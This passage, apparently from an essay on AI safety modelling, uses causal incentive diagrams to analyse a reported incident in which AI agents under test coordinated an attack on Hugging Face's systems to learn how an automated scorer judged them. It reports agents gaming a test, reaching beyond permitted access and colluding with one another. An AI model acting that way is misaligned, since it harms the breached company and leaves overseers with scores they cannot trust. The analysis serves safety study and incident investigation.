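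A designer's diagram of such a test might contain only the agent's work, its answer, an automated scorer and the score. The path from the answer through the scorer to the score admits a control incentive on the scorer's verdict, so the designer could have predicted attempts to fool the scorer. The designer could also reasonably have expected more attempts on the hardest tasks, where honest work had little chance of raising the score. OpenAI found the worst behaviour on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%.

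Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the test scored them. On their account, the agents acted through Hugging Face's systems to learn about the scorer, and this knowledge affected their later answers and scores. The diagram has no variable for the outside company, so the graphical criterion couldn't have flagged this path.

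A single-agent diagram would also have left out the cooperation between agents. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and some 700 joined the attack.

Players in a standard causal game already know the mechanism variables, including the scorer's rule, so they gain nothing by investigating it. These agents didn't know how the scorer worked and behaved as though finding out was valuable. A model that allows for such ignorance could represent this motive to investigate, though the modeller would still have to anticipate where an agent might look for information.

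The causal path we draw from the attack to the score depends on what we conclude about the agents' motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes OpenAI's initial account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. In a diagram of that account, the attack raises the score by supplying answers. In a diagram based on the later investigation, the agents could already produce answers, and the attack helps them learn what the scorer would accept. Protecting the answers better would remove the motive only under the initial account.

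The evidence for the second comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal their real motives. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left the prompt it gave the agents out of its own report.

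The incident is also relevant to whether trained systems pursue reward itself. The agents went to great lengths to raise their scores on a test, though there is no public evidence that those scores would have changed their weights. They may have learned to value high scores, or training may have reinforced smaller forms of cheating that carried over to the test. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks during training miss some unintended ways of earning reward. The incident alone is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

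According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, including how training produced those motives. Incident logs would still omit runs where agents had a similar incentive and did nothing unusual. Without a count of those runs, nobody can estimate how often an incentive in the diagram leads to the behaviour.
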